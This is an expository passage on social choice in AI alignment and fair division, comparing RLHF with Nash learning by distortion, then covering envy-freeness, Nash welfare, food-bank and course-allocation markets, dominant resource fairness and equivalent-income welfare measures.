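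*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that average utility could be as low as half the best achievable.

They assume that each person's utility for any answer lies between 0 and 1, and that the chance of picking x over y is

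1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The number β is the same for everyone and measures how closely choices follow utilities. If β is 5, the earlier example corresponds to a majority that values A at 0.4 and B at 0, and a minority that values A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is 0.24 for A and 0.40 for B, so picking A gives a ratio of 0.40/0.24, or about 1.67.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

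D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with an unlimited number of people. To see why, let β be 5 and suppose there are a great many answers. One of them is special. It is worth 1 to 4.8 percent of people, who get nothing from the others. Everyone else values each of the other answers at 0.02 and the special one at 0. The few devoted supporters then exactly balance the many people with a slight preference the other way, and every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.048 and the others have 0.019, a ratio of about 2.5, but nothing in the comparisons shows which answer is special.

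Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in more than half of comparisons, instead of relying on a single score. The table compares its guarantee with an upper bound for RLHF when there is no limit on how far the model can move from the original.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion guarantee for Nash learning (D) | Distortion guarantee for RLHF (D²) |
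|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

RLHF may do better than the guarantee in the last column, but for large β its true worst case is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning. Both guarantees are better when people choose more erratically. When choices are near 50–50, the share of people who pick an answer rises almost in proportion to how much they prefer it, so the totals reflect how strong the preferences are. When people almost always pick their favorite, the totals show only how many people prefer each answer.

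RLHF can do far worse once the developer limits how far the model may move from the original. Let β be 10, and suppose almost everyone values answers a, b and c at 0.1, 0 and 1, while one person in 5,000 values them at 0, 1 and 0. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons are between c and one of the others. Both a and b almost always lose, but b wins slightly more often because of its rare supporters, so it gets a higher score than a. If the original model hardly ever writes c and the limit stops it from learning to, RLHF makes it write b, although a's average utility is 500 times b's. Nash learning uses the direct comparison of a and b, which a wins 73 percent of the time. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β in such cases, and that it has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare. The guarantee for Nash learning stays at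 D.

So a minority of 40 percent can lose when it should win. A minority of one in 5,000 can also wrongly win, and Nash learning fixes only this second problem. It still picks A in the example with A and B, because A wins 53 percent of the time.

These results also rest on comparisons between people that the theory doesn't justify. The shared β counts one person's hesitation the same as another's, and the ratio depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If we add 1 to everyone's utility for both answers, picking A still loses 0.16 on average, but the ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.13. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, are more open about their choice of scale. They normalise preferences, which they describe as giving all voters equal influence, and explain that otherwise one voter with an enormous utility for one option could make the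 distortion infinite. The normalisation excludes such voters, known as utility monsters, by assumption.

### Different answers for different groups

Much of the loss occurs because everyone gets the same answers. A chatbot with some information about its users can avoid this. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that may overlap, such as parents and people who work from home. The method learns a mix of answers for each group and gives each user a blend of the mixes for the groups they belong to. With enough data, it achieves the bound D for every group at once, from one comparison per user. If the members of a group share a favorite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

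One test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The ratings served as true utilities, and each method received only one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, and 1.12 when coffees were served at random. Learning the whole population's preferences was therefore worse for some group than choosing at random. The simulated choices always favored the coffee the person had rated higher. The theory offers no guarantee in that case, which makes the result more encouraging.

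The method compares each group's welfare only with the highest welfare a single mix could give that group, so it doesn't require weighing a gain for coffee experts against a loss for parents. This works when one user's answer takes nothing away from another's, but a care agency with 12 hours to divide can't give every group the division it likes best.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum think developers should collect a different kind of data. They prove that no method using only comparisons can always find the model the developer would most prefer. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a prompt about style. A developer who cares more about medicine and one who cares more about style would agree about which answer is better on each prompt, and so supply identical comparisons. But they want different models, and a method given the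 same data must choose the same model for both.

In one study, raters said how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. The reward model then learned to match these amounts, so an improvement worth $5 counted as much as five improvements worth $1. Five raters gave more than 25,000 of these judgments and reported that each took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison.

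In one experiment, raters judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favored the model they preferred in 90 percent of cases, against 83 percent for training on comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum also trained a small language model on each kind of data, with these results:

| Test | Trained on comparisons | Trained on willingness to pay |
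|---|---|---|
| Favors the answer that raters preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the better answer differs in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where it differs in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The second row is weak evidence, because a model can score well on it just by learning what the developer trained it on. The next two rows are more informative, and show that the model gave up some style for substance, which is the purpose of the method. But the gain in substance was small, and another language model classified the cases as style or substance.

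The usual objection to measuring welfare in money applies here: richer people can pay more. Suppose the 60 percent who prefer A would each pay £2 for it, and the 40 percent who prefer B would each pay £5. Measured in money, B wins by an average of 80p per person. But if the second group is so much richer that £5 matters to them only as much as £1 matters to the first group, A should win.

The proposal handles this in two ways, and neither is adequate for a system that serves people with conflicting interests. First, Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This is variance normalisation again, so it removes the extra influence of rich people, but also that of people to whom the answers matter more. They justify it with a theorem that multiplying a reward function by a constant changes nothing, which is true for one person but not when people get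 different constants.

Second, they say that the target is the developer's own preference, which the raters help to measure, so they are not combining the preferences of different people. That reply is reasonable for a company that wants to sell a good product, but it leaves out the interests of anyone whose preferences differ from the developer's. The raters also never paid anything, so a rater who wanted more influence on a particular topic could name a higher price there.

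### Repairs that keep the comparisons

Aouad and colleagues change the fitting step instead. Their sign estimator fits scores to agree with as many individual choices as possible, ignoring how large the gaps between scores are. For any two answers, it aims to give the higher score to the one people choose more than half the time. That answer also has the higher average utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount.

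In tests on simulated users modeled on real people, which did not require symmetry, the sign estimator reduced the share of cases in which the reward model disagreed with the population's average preference from 12 percent with standard RLHF to 8 percent. But symmetry fails in the example with A and B, where a large group has a mild preference and a smaller group has a strong one, and there the sign estimator picks A, as RLHF does. It is least reliable when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, a situation allocators often face.

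Asking each person for two comparisons would reveal more. A 53 percent win for A could also come from a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.12. If people answered the same question twice and their errors were independent, about half of that population would contradict themselves, compared with 13 percent of the divided population. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. A developer could then maximize Nash welfare, or follow another rule, instead of maximizing the average. Halpern and colleagues add that response times may also show how strongly people feel. All of these methods still require the assumption that one person's hesitation or delay means the same as another's.

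*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit how a trained model weighs people against one another. It describes a model by its impact, a list of how far the model's choices move each feature of the outcome compared with choosing at random. Suppose a program that allocates kidneys has an impact of 3 on years of life gained and −1 on priority for long waits. Someone who puts a weight of 2 on the first and 1 on the second gets 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5 from the program. Someone whose weights are 1 and 4 gets 1 × 3 + 4 × (−1) = −1, and would do better with random choices.

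A developer can then choose a weight for each person and find the achievable impact with the highest weighted total. They can also require that nobody loses more than a set amount, or maximize the welfare of the worst-off person. If they are mainly concerned that people will misreport their preferences, they can follow the preferences of one person drawn at random, which gives nobody a reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate such rules with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

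Giving each person an explicit weight is a clear improvement on pooling everyone's choices, because people can see the weights and object to them. But the developer first has to estimate each person's preferences separately. If the estimates come from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, someone who answers more consistently appears to have stronger preferences, and equal weights then give that person more influence.

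### Whether to aggregate preferences at all

All these methods treat a rater's choice as a sign of what the rater wants, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it usually isn't. Developers ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, so the choices are judgments about how well an answer meets a standard. A rater can judge an answer more helpful without having any use for it.

This changes how much weight the 60 and 40 percent in the first example should get. If A and B are answers that the users themselves will rely on, the minority's 5 units may reflect a larger stake, and ignoring it is a loss. If A and B are two ways of dividing care among Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the raters are strangers judging which is fairer, the 5 units reflect how strongly the minority feels, which is a poor reason to give it extra influence over other people's care. Average utility, the measure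 used in the work on distortion, is the right target only in the first case.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Most say yes. Counting everyone equally makes sense if the aim is to please users, but copyright holders might reasonably have a veto if the aim is to decide what the model should do. For judgments about harm, developers could give more weight to the people most exposed to it, both because their interests should take priority and because they tend to know more about it. On this view, developers should judge a rule for combining ratings by how well it serves an aim they have defended separately.

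This criticism seems right about what ratings measure, but developers still need to combine them. People disagree about standards too, and a developer has to settle on one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want developers to choose deliberately how to combine ratings, starting with who gets to rate. Developers have often recruited raters through online labor platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a representative sample of the people a system will affect, as organizers do for citizens' assemblies, or letting those people elect representatives. Some, such as small children, would need others to speak for them. A care agency that hired its raters online could give every rater an equal say and still hear from nobody who depends on home care.

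## Dividing fairly without comparing welfare

A care agency can avoid comparing people's gains if it asks each person only about the shares on offer. If neither Ana nor Ben would swap their share for the other's, the agency can defend the split to both without knowing who benefits more from an hour of care. Economists and computer scientists have built a theory of fair division on tests like this, and several large systems use it.

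Suppose the agency has 12 hours of care and 12 rides a week for Ana and Ben. Ana values a care hour at 3 and a ride at 1, while Ben values a care hour at 1 and a ride at 2. The value of a share is the total value of the hours and rides in it. Each person's numbers are on their own scale, so we can't tell from Ana's 3 and Ben's 2 which of them gains more.

### Tests that use each person's own values

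The main tests include Pareto efficiency and envy-freeness, introduced earlier, and proportionality. A split among n people is proportional if each person considers their own share worth at least 1/n of the whole.

If Ana and Ben each get six hours and six rides, Ana's share is worth 24 to her out of a possible 48, and Ben's is worth 18 to him out of 36. The split is proportional, and envy-free because the shares are identical, but it isn't efficient. If Ana trades her six rides for Ben's six hours, the value of her share to her rises to 36 and the value of his to him rises to 24. The new split is still envy-free, since each values the other's share at only 12.

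In an envy-free split among n people, each person values their own share at least as much as any other, and so at no less than 1/n of the total. Every envy-free split is therefore proportional. With three or more people, a proportional split can still leave someone envious. Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, give an example in which one of three people values her own share at 10 out of 30, exactly a third of the total, but envies someone whose share she values at 12.

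### Equal budgets and Nash welfare

The agency could find the better split by setting up a small market. It gives Ana and Ben 12 tokens each, which they can spend only on care and rides. It then looks for prices at which both buy the best share they can afford and nothing is left over. Economists call the result a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes.

Here a price of one token per hour of care and one per ride works. Ana gets 3 units of value per token from care and 1 from rides, so she buys all 12 hours. Ben gets more from rides, so he buys all 12 rides. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's share but chose differently. The split is also efficient. A share that Ana likes better would cost more than 12 tokens, and one that Ben likes at least as much as his own would cost at least 12. Making Ana better off without harming Ben would therefore take more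 than 24 tokens' worth of goods, and the agency has only 24. The same reasoning applies to making Ben better off without harming Ana.

Maximizing Nash welfare, the product of the two people's values, gives the same split. The product here is 36 × 24 = 864. Moving one ride to Ana lowers it to 814, and moving one care hour to Ben lowers it to 825. The two methods always agree when goods are divisible and each person's total value is the sum of the values of the goods they receive.

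Multiplying Ana's numbers by 10 changes neither result. She still gets three times as much per token from care as from rides, and every product is ten times as large, so the same division still has the largest product. Maximizing the utilitarian sum would now give her everything, because an hour of care adds 30 for her and 1 for Ben, and a ride adds 10 for her and 2 for him.

Ana can't gain by inflating all her numbers, but either of them may gain by misreporting how they value one good relative to the other. Suppose Ben claims to value a care hour at 2 and a ride at 1. The price of care rises to 4/3 of a token and the price of a ride falls to 2/3. Ana can now afford only 9 hours, and Ben gets the other 3 and all 12 rides. By his true values, his share is worth 27, up from 24.

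The lie works because Ana and Ben are the only buyers. If there were two people like Ana, two like Ben and twice the supply, the same lie by one Ben would leave him with 6 hours and 6 rides, worth 18, because the honest Ben would buy the other 18 rides. In large markets one person has little influence over prices, so lying rarely helps.

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In this example, each of three simple rules lacks one of the desirable properties:

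| Rule | Result for Ana and Ben | Efficient | Envy-free | Strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split everything equally | 6 hours and 6 rides each | No | Yes | Yes |
| Draw a name, and let that person take whatever they want | One of them gets everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equal budgets or Nash welfare | Ana gets the care, Ben the rides | Yes | Yes | No |

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980. Any strategy-proof rule whose results are always efficient must work like the one in the second row, drawing a person at random and carrying out that person's wishes, with others settling only the ties. The theorem assumes that people might have any preferences over the possible results. A rule can do better when people's preferences are more predictable.

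Repeating an allocation also helps. Elokda and colleagues consider a fast lane with room for half the drivers on each of two days. Each driver gets one token, which allows one day's use of the lane, and has an even chance of being in a hurry on any day. If a trip in a hurry matters more than three times as much as an ordinary trip, every driver does best to use the token on the first day only if in a hurry, because it would then be gone for the second. The same idea underlies what they call a karma economy, in which people bid tokens for priority and the system hands the spent tokens back to everyone. The tokens let each driver weigh today's trip against their own future trips, and nobody has to decide whether one driver's hurry matters more than another's.

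### Indivisible items

Hours and rides are easy to share out, but a stairlift has to go to one person. The table below applies numbers from Amanatidis and colleagues to five pieces of equipment.

| | Stairlift | Bath seat | Walking frame | Grab rail | Recliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Chloe | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No split of these items is proportional, so none is envy-free either. To get a third of her total, Chloe needs the stairlift or all four of the other items. If she takes the four, either Ana or Ben gets nothing. If she takes the stairlift, Ana needs three of the remaining items and Ben needs two, but only four are left.

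Researchers have therefore weakened the tests. A split is envy-free up to one item if, whenever one person envies another, removing one item from the other's share would end the envy. Suppose Ana gets the walking frame and the rail, Ben the bath seat and the recliner, and Chloe the stairlift. Ana values her share at 4 and Ben's at 9, but she would value his at only 3 without the recliner. Removing the stairlift from Chloe's share would end Ana's envy of Chloe.

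This test is easy to pass, since letting people take turns picking their favorite remaining item always works. Whoever picks earlier in each round never envies someone who picks later. The later person doesn't envy the earlier one either if we ignore the earlier person's first pick, because the later person then chooses first from that point on.

It can also be too weak. Ana would stop envying Ben if he lost his best item, but that gives her little reason to be satisfied. Envy-freeness up to any item (EFX) requires the envy to end whichever item we remove from the other person's share. The split above fails because Ben's share without the bath seat would still be worth 6 to Ana. A split that gives Ana the rail and the recliner, and Ben the bath seat and the walking frame, passes.

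The maximin share is a weaker form of proportionality. It is the most a person could be sure of getting if they divided the items into one bundle per person and then received the bundle they liked least. Ana's is 6, because she could put the stairlift in one bundle, the recliner in another, and the other three items in the third. Ben's is 7 and Chloe's is 6. The first split gives Ana less than her maximin share, but the second gives everyone more than theirs, with 8 for Ana, 10 for Ben and 20 for Chloe.

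Even the second split is wasteful. If Ana gives Ben the rail in exchange for the bath seat, he is as well off as before and she goes from 8 to 9. None of the weakened tests rules out this kind of waste, so an agency should check efficiency separately.

Maximizing Nash welfare, the product of people's values, ensures both efficiency and envy-freeness up to one item. Suppose Ana would still envy Ben no matter which one of his items were removed. Then moving some item from Ben to Ana would raise her total by a larger factor than it would lower his, so the product would rise. Amanatidis and colleagues report a proof that Nash welfare is the only function of people's values whose maximization always has both properties. However, finding the maximum can be slow, and when they wrote, no one had found a fast method that guarantees both properties.

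Stronger guarantees may be impossible. With three or more people, sometimes every split gives someone less than their maximin share, although there is always a split that gives everyone at least two thirds of it. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) describes a case with three people and eight items in which no split satisfies EFX, but in that case the value of an item depends on what else a person has. When values add up, an EFX split always exists for three people. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) lists the general question as open, and in November *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation and Two Compatible* (2026) added only special cases, such as four people with at most nine items.

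### What the zero point decides

A more general argument for Nash welfare applies to any set of options. It starts from Sen's finding that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when each person's cardinal utilities are on a private scale. According to Hall and colleagues, this changes if the ranking may also refer to a single benchmark, such as no service, that everyone likes less than any real option. The designer must then rank options by multiplying together people's gains over the benchmark, each raised to a fixed power. If the rule treats everyone alike, the powers are equal and the product is Nash welfare.

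Elokda and colleagues conclude that the benchmark allows trading one person's gain against another's without comparing people. That seems too strong, because the choice of benchmark can decide who gets more, just as a comparison would. Suppose Ana and Ben share 12 hours of care a week and each values every hour equally. Ana's daughter already gives her 6 hours a week, and Ben has no help. If the agency measures gains from what each person has without the program, maximizing Nash welfare gives them 6 hours each, and Ana ends up with 12 in all. If it measures from no care at all, Ana gets 3 hours and Ben gets 9, so both end up with 9. Ana and Ben value care the same way in both calculations, so the split depends on whether the agency counts the daughter's help, which is a question about fairness.

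The solar households discussed earlier raise the same problem. Matt and colleagues show that several existing rules for limiting solar output are one rule with different reference points. Suppose two homes can each generate 6 kilowatts. The first uses 4 and the second uses 2, and the grid can accept 3 kilowatts of exports in total. If the operator measures from zero generation, each home generates 4.5 kilowatts, so the first exports 0.5 and the second 2.5. If the operator measures from each home's own use, each exports half of its surplus, so the first exports 1 and the second 2.

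The rule in that example is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the main rival to Nash welfare. It gives everyone the same fraction of the distance from their benchmark to the best they could get if no one else had a claim. Matt and colleagues prefer it because Nash welfare can make someone worse off when the options improve. Suppose Ana and Ben could each get up to 100 on their own scales, and the best compromise gives them 75 each. Then a new plan becomes available that gives Ana 100 and Ben 70. Maximizing Nash welfare means switching to it, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, and Ben loses 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would use the new plan most of the time and Ben's favorite the rest, which gives both of them an average of about 77. This protects Ben, but it requires a second reference point, the best each person could get, and the zero-one rule also sets everyone's worst and best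 to a common range.

So with Nash welfare, the agency doesn't have to find out whether an hour matters more to Ana or to Ben. But Caradonna and Raines showed that Nash welfare is also a sum, in units of proportional gain, and the agency must choose a benchmark to measure those gains from. Nash welfare still helps an agency with poor data, because a benchmark is easier to state, publish and argue about than a number for how much someone benefits.

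### Three systems in use

Feeding America, a US charity, distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks through a market with artificial money. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the system, which Prendergast helped design. Until 2005, the charity offered each truckload to whichever food bank had received the least relative to its need. This equalized pounds of food, but the charity didn't know what food banks already had, and it offered potatoes to Idaho when the warehouse there was full of them.

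Feeding America's food banks now bid for truckloads in two sealed auctions each weekday, using a currency called shares. Every night the charity redistributes the spent shares. The designers worried that a market would favor large food banks with more staff, so smaller ones can borrow shares, bid jointly, or let a Feeding America employee bid for them.

The bids showed how much needs differed. A food bank could get 49 pounds of fruit and vegetables for the price of one pound of cereal. Food banks that mainly bought cheap food got 66 percent more of it than under the old system, and 10 percent more expensive food. This was partly because better-supplied food banks left shares unspent. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or $115 million a year, and finds that small food banks got 72 percent more pounds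 per client than large ones.

The market was still running in late 2025, when KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) followed a bidder in Missouri. He won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a truckload of baby formula, which went for 40,000, more than his food bank's entire balance. The price shows that another food bank was willing to give up a great deal for the formula, but not that the babies it serves needed it more.

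The Wharton School assigns business students to courses with a system closer to the textbook market. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a large-scale version of competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Students report how much they value each course, and a computer looks for prices at which the best schedule each student can afford fits the available seats. Such prices may not exist when seats are indivisible and budgets are exactly equal, so the method lets budgets differ slightly and courses be slightly over- or undersubscribed. A newer algorithm, now in use, has eliminated these mismatches on real course data and reduces what students can gain by misreporting their values.

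According to *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024), several business schools have adopted this approach in place of auctions in which students had to bid strategically. Wharton used Course Match again for fall 2026, giving every student 5,000 tokens, plus 500 for completing a survey (*Fall 2026 Course Match Newsletter*, 2026). The bonus gives some students a tenth more buying power for a reason unrelated to their claim to a course. Equal budgets otherwise suit this setting well, because the students are all taking the same degree and few of them would be badly harmed by missing a class.

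Computing clusters often use dominant resource fairness. A user's dominant resource is the one they take the largest share of, and the rule tries to equalize those shares across users. Suppose a cluster has 60 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ana's jobs needs 1 processor and 5 gigabytes, and each of Ben's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. If they split each resource in half, each can run 10 jobs. Under dominant resource fairness, each can run 15, with Ana using 75 percent of the memory and Ben 75 percent of the processors.

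This rule is efficient, envy-free and strategy-proof, which is possible because it assumes that jobs need resources in fixed proportions. If Ana falsely claims to need 10 gigabytes per job, she gets about 83 gigabytes but only 8 processors, so she can run 8 jobs instead of 15.

Scheduling software for AI training offers the rule. Huawei Cloud's *DRF* recommends it for batch training jobs, reasoning that users have the same rights to resources but need different amounts. The rule is on by default in the Volcano scheduler, according to DaoCloud's *DRF (Dominant Resource Fairness) Scheduling Policy*. In the older Hadoop system, an administrator has to turn it on. Apache Hadoop's *Fair Scheduler* explains that the default setting considers only memory, so it would overlook how many processors Ben is using. These manuals describe how the rule works but give no evidence of how much users gain from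 it.

Equal budgets don't help people equally if some are better at spending them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions in which AI assistants bid for scarce resources on their users' behalf, perhaps with a special currency. It also cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals. Course Match largely avoids this problem because the same program does the buying for everyone.

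### Equal claims and unequal needs

The most serious objection to these methods is that an equal claim to resources is worth less to someone who needs more of them. Suppose the agency has only the 12 hours of care to divide. Ben is disabled and needs 8 hours of help a week to get washed, dressed and fed, while Ana needs none. An equal split gives them 6 hours each. Ana can use hers for company and trips out, but Ben still needs 2 more hours to do what Ana could do before she received any care.

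The split is efficient, proportional and envy-free. Ben doesn't envy Ana's share, because it is the same as his. Ana can dress herself and Ben can't, but the agency can't hand out that ability. Under the utilitarian sum, Sen's disabled person could get less than an equal share because they benefit less from the same resources. Equal budgets prevent that, but they don't provide extra help.

Tokens that people can save have a similar limit. They help someone who is occasionally desperate, who can save them on ordinary days, but someone who is desperate every day can't do this and gets no more than anyone else.

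The agency could correct the split in at least three ways. It could give Ben 10 tokens and Ana 2. It could maximize a product in which Ben's hours have an exponent of 10 and Ana's have an exponent of 2. Or it could keep the exponents equal and set Ben's zero point at 8 hours, so that only hours beyond the eighth count as a gain for him. Each method gives Ben 10 hours and Ana 2, and each relies on the judgment that Ben with 8 hours is about as well off as Ana with none.

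That is a level comparison, so the agency has still compared welfare. But it has made only one comparison, which a nurse could assess and Ben could dispute, and it can divide the remaining 4 hours without making any more. Feeding America does something similar. It hands out shares according to a measure of need based on how many poor people live in each area and how often people at different levels of poverty use food banks. A committee of food bank directors hears appeals from those who think the formula leaves something out. The charity decides how much buying power each food bank has, and the bidding then determines what kind of food each one gets.

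This combination seems more promising than either equal budgets or a full measure of welfare. It works less well when needs exceed the supply. If Ben needed 14 hours to reach Ana's starting point, meeting his need first would give him all 12, and the combination would face the same objection as maximin.

### Lotteries for a single item

Fair-division tests are little help in deciding which of two patients should get a single kidney that both need. Neither choice is envy-free, since the patient who goes without will envy the one who gets the kidney. Both choices are envy-free up to one item, because removing the kidney ends the envy, and both give each patient their maximin share, which is zero. The usual remedy is a lottery that gives each patient an even chance. Neither then prefers the other's position before the draw, although the loser will afterwards.

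Random serial dictatorship, in which people pick in a random order, is a common way to allocate several items. It is strategy-proof, since nobody gains by picking anything other than their favorite remaining item. But it can give everyone worse chances than another lottery would. Suppose an agency has two care home places, one in the north and one in the south, and four people are waiting. Two prefer the north and two the south, but all would accept either. Picking in random order gives each person a 5 in 12 chance of the home they prefer and a 1 in 12 chance of the other. If the agency instead tossed a coin for each home between the two people who prefer it, everyone would have a 1 in 2 chance of the home they prefer.

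In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) prove that no truthful method based only on people's rankings can improve on the worst-case inefficiency of random serial dictatorship by more than 28 percent. They measure inefficiency by putting everyone's utility on a common scale, using the range between each person's best and worst efficient outcomes. An agency can therefore run random serial dictatorship without comparing people's welfare, but it needs some form of comparison to measure how much welfare the method loses.

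Equal chances are hardest to defend when patients would benefit very unequally. Suppose two patients will die without a ventilator and only one is available. With it, the first patient has a 90 percent chance of survival and the second has a 30 percent chance. A coin toss saves 0.6 lives on average, while giving the ventilator to the first patient saves 0.9. A hospital that chooses the first patient is comparing how much each would gain, but it can measure that gain in chances of survival, without a scale of welfare.

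## Equivalent income

A hospital with one ventilator can compare patients by their chances of survival, but many allocators serve people who differ in several ways at once. For example, one client of a care agency may be ill but well off, while another is healthy but poor. Equivalent income puts both on a single monetary scale. A person's equivalent income is the amount that, combined with full health, they would find exactly as good as their actual income and health.

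Suppose Ana earns €500 a week and has a painful chronic illness. She would give up at most €200 a week to be rid of it, so her present life is as good to her as being healthy on €300. Ben earns €400 and has the same illness, but he minds it less and would give up only €30. Chloe earns €350 and is healthy. Ana has the lowest equivalent income, €300 compared with €350 for Chloe and €370 for Ben, even though Chloe earns the least.

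If a person has income y and health h, and H is full health, their equivalent income y* is the income that makes them indifferent between (y, h) and (y*, H). It equals y minus their willingness to pay for full health. The definition extends to other things that matter, such as housing or companionship, once each has a reference level.

Using willingness to pay in this way does not favor people who can pay more. Suppose a fourth client, Dan, has the same illness as Ana, earns €150 and would pay €40 to be healthy. His equivalent income is €110, which makes him the worst off of the four. If the agency instead treated willingness to pay as the size of the benefit, it would value curing Ana five times as much as curing Dan.

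### Two principles and an assumption

Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, build measures of this kind on two principles. The first is that two people with the same situation and preferences are equally well off. The second is that if a person finds one situation at least as good as another, it gives them at least as much welfare. They defend the second principle on grounds of autonomy. If Ana would rather be healthy on €320 than ill on €500, a planner who scores the second life higher is overriding her judgment about her own life.

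These principles are not enough to compare Ana with Chloe, because they have different preferences. The principles establish only that Ana is as well off as she would be if healthy on €300. To compare the two women, we also have to assume that among healthy people, whoever has more income is better off, whatever their preferences. Chloe, who is healthy on €350, is then better off than Ana. This assumption resembles the one Robbins was willing to make, that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, but it applies only to people in full health and is not about how they feel.

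*Behavioral Welfare Economics and Redistribution* (Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2013) presents a theorem that limits how we can compare welfare. Suppose we respect people's preferences and choose a line of situations, each with more of something than the last, along which people with more always count as better off. We must then compare any two people by finding the point on that line that each considers as good as their own situation. For equivalent income, the line consists of all situations in which a person is fully healthy, and only income varies.

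Two older measures use other references. Money-metric utility is the lowest income a person would need, at fixed reference prices, to buy something they find as good as what they have. In the efficient split of 12 hours of care and 12 rides from the section on fair division, Ana gets all the care and Ben all the rides. An hour is worth three rides to Ana, and a ride is worth two hours to Ben. If the reference prices are €30 for an hour and €20 for a ride, Ana scores €360 and Ben €240. Swapping the two prices also swaps their scores. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (Capéau, De Sadeleer and Maes, 2025) shows that changing the reference prices can reverse the ranking of two people even when they have the same goods.

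Ray utility is the fraction of a fixed bundle that a person finds as good as what they have. If the bundle is all 12 hours and all 12 rides, Ana's share is as good to her as 9 of each, so she scores 0.75. Ben's share is as good to him as 8 of each, so he scores 0.67.

Market prices are an obvious reference for goods that people can buy. Health has no market price, which is one reason to use a fixed level of health as the reference instead.

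All three measures use only the order of a person's preferences, so they ignore attitudes to risk. Matthew Adler favors an alternative that uses preferences between gambles. The planner chooses one good situation and one bad one, and treats each as equally good for everyone. Each person's preferences between gambles then determine how other situations score for them. This resembles the zero-one rule, except that everyone shares the two fixed points. Adler and Decancq say that researchers have seldom applied this method, whereas equivalent income and related measures have a sizeable empirical literature.

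### Changing the reference

Suppose the agency takes Ana's illness as the reference instead of full health. Ana and Ben are already at the reference, so their scores are their incomes. Chloe would need another €100 a week to accept the illness, so she scores €450.

| | Weekly income | Health | Equivalent income with full health as reference | Equivalent income with Ana's illness as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
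| Ana | €500 | Ill | €300 | €500 |
| Ben | €400 | Ill | €370 | €400 |
| Chloe | €350 | Healthy | €350 | €450 |

Nobody's income, health or preferences have changed, but the order has completely reversed. Ana was the worst off and is now the best off.

Fleurbaey and Schokkaert argue that full health is the right reference because any other can ignore how much people mind being ill. If the reference is the illness Ana and Ben share, Ana counts as better off just because she earns €100 more, even though she finds the illness much harder to live with. If the reference is full health, people's feelings about health are ignored only when everyone in the comparison is healthy, and then none of them has a complaint about their health.

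This is a good argument for health, and it would lead the agency to put Ana first. It is harder to extend to things with no natural maximum, such as social contact. Some people want to see friends every day and others twice a week. Adler and Decancq describe a proposal to use each person's own ideal as the reference. But someone who has learned to live without company may have a very modest ideal, and would then count as lacking nothing.

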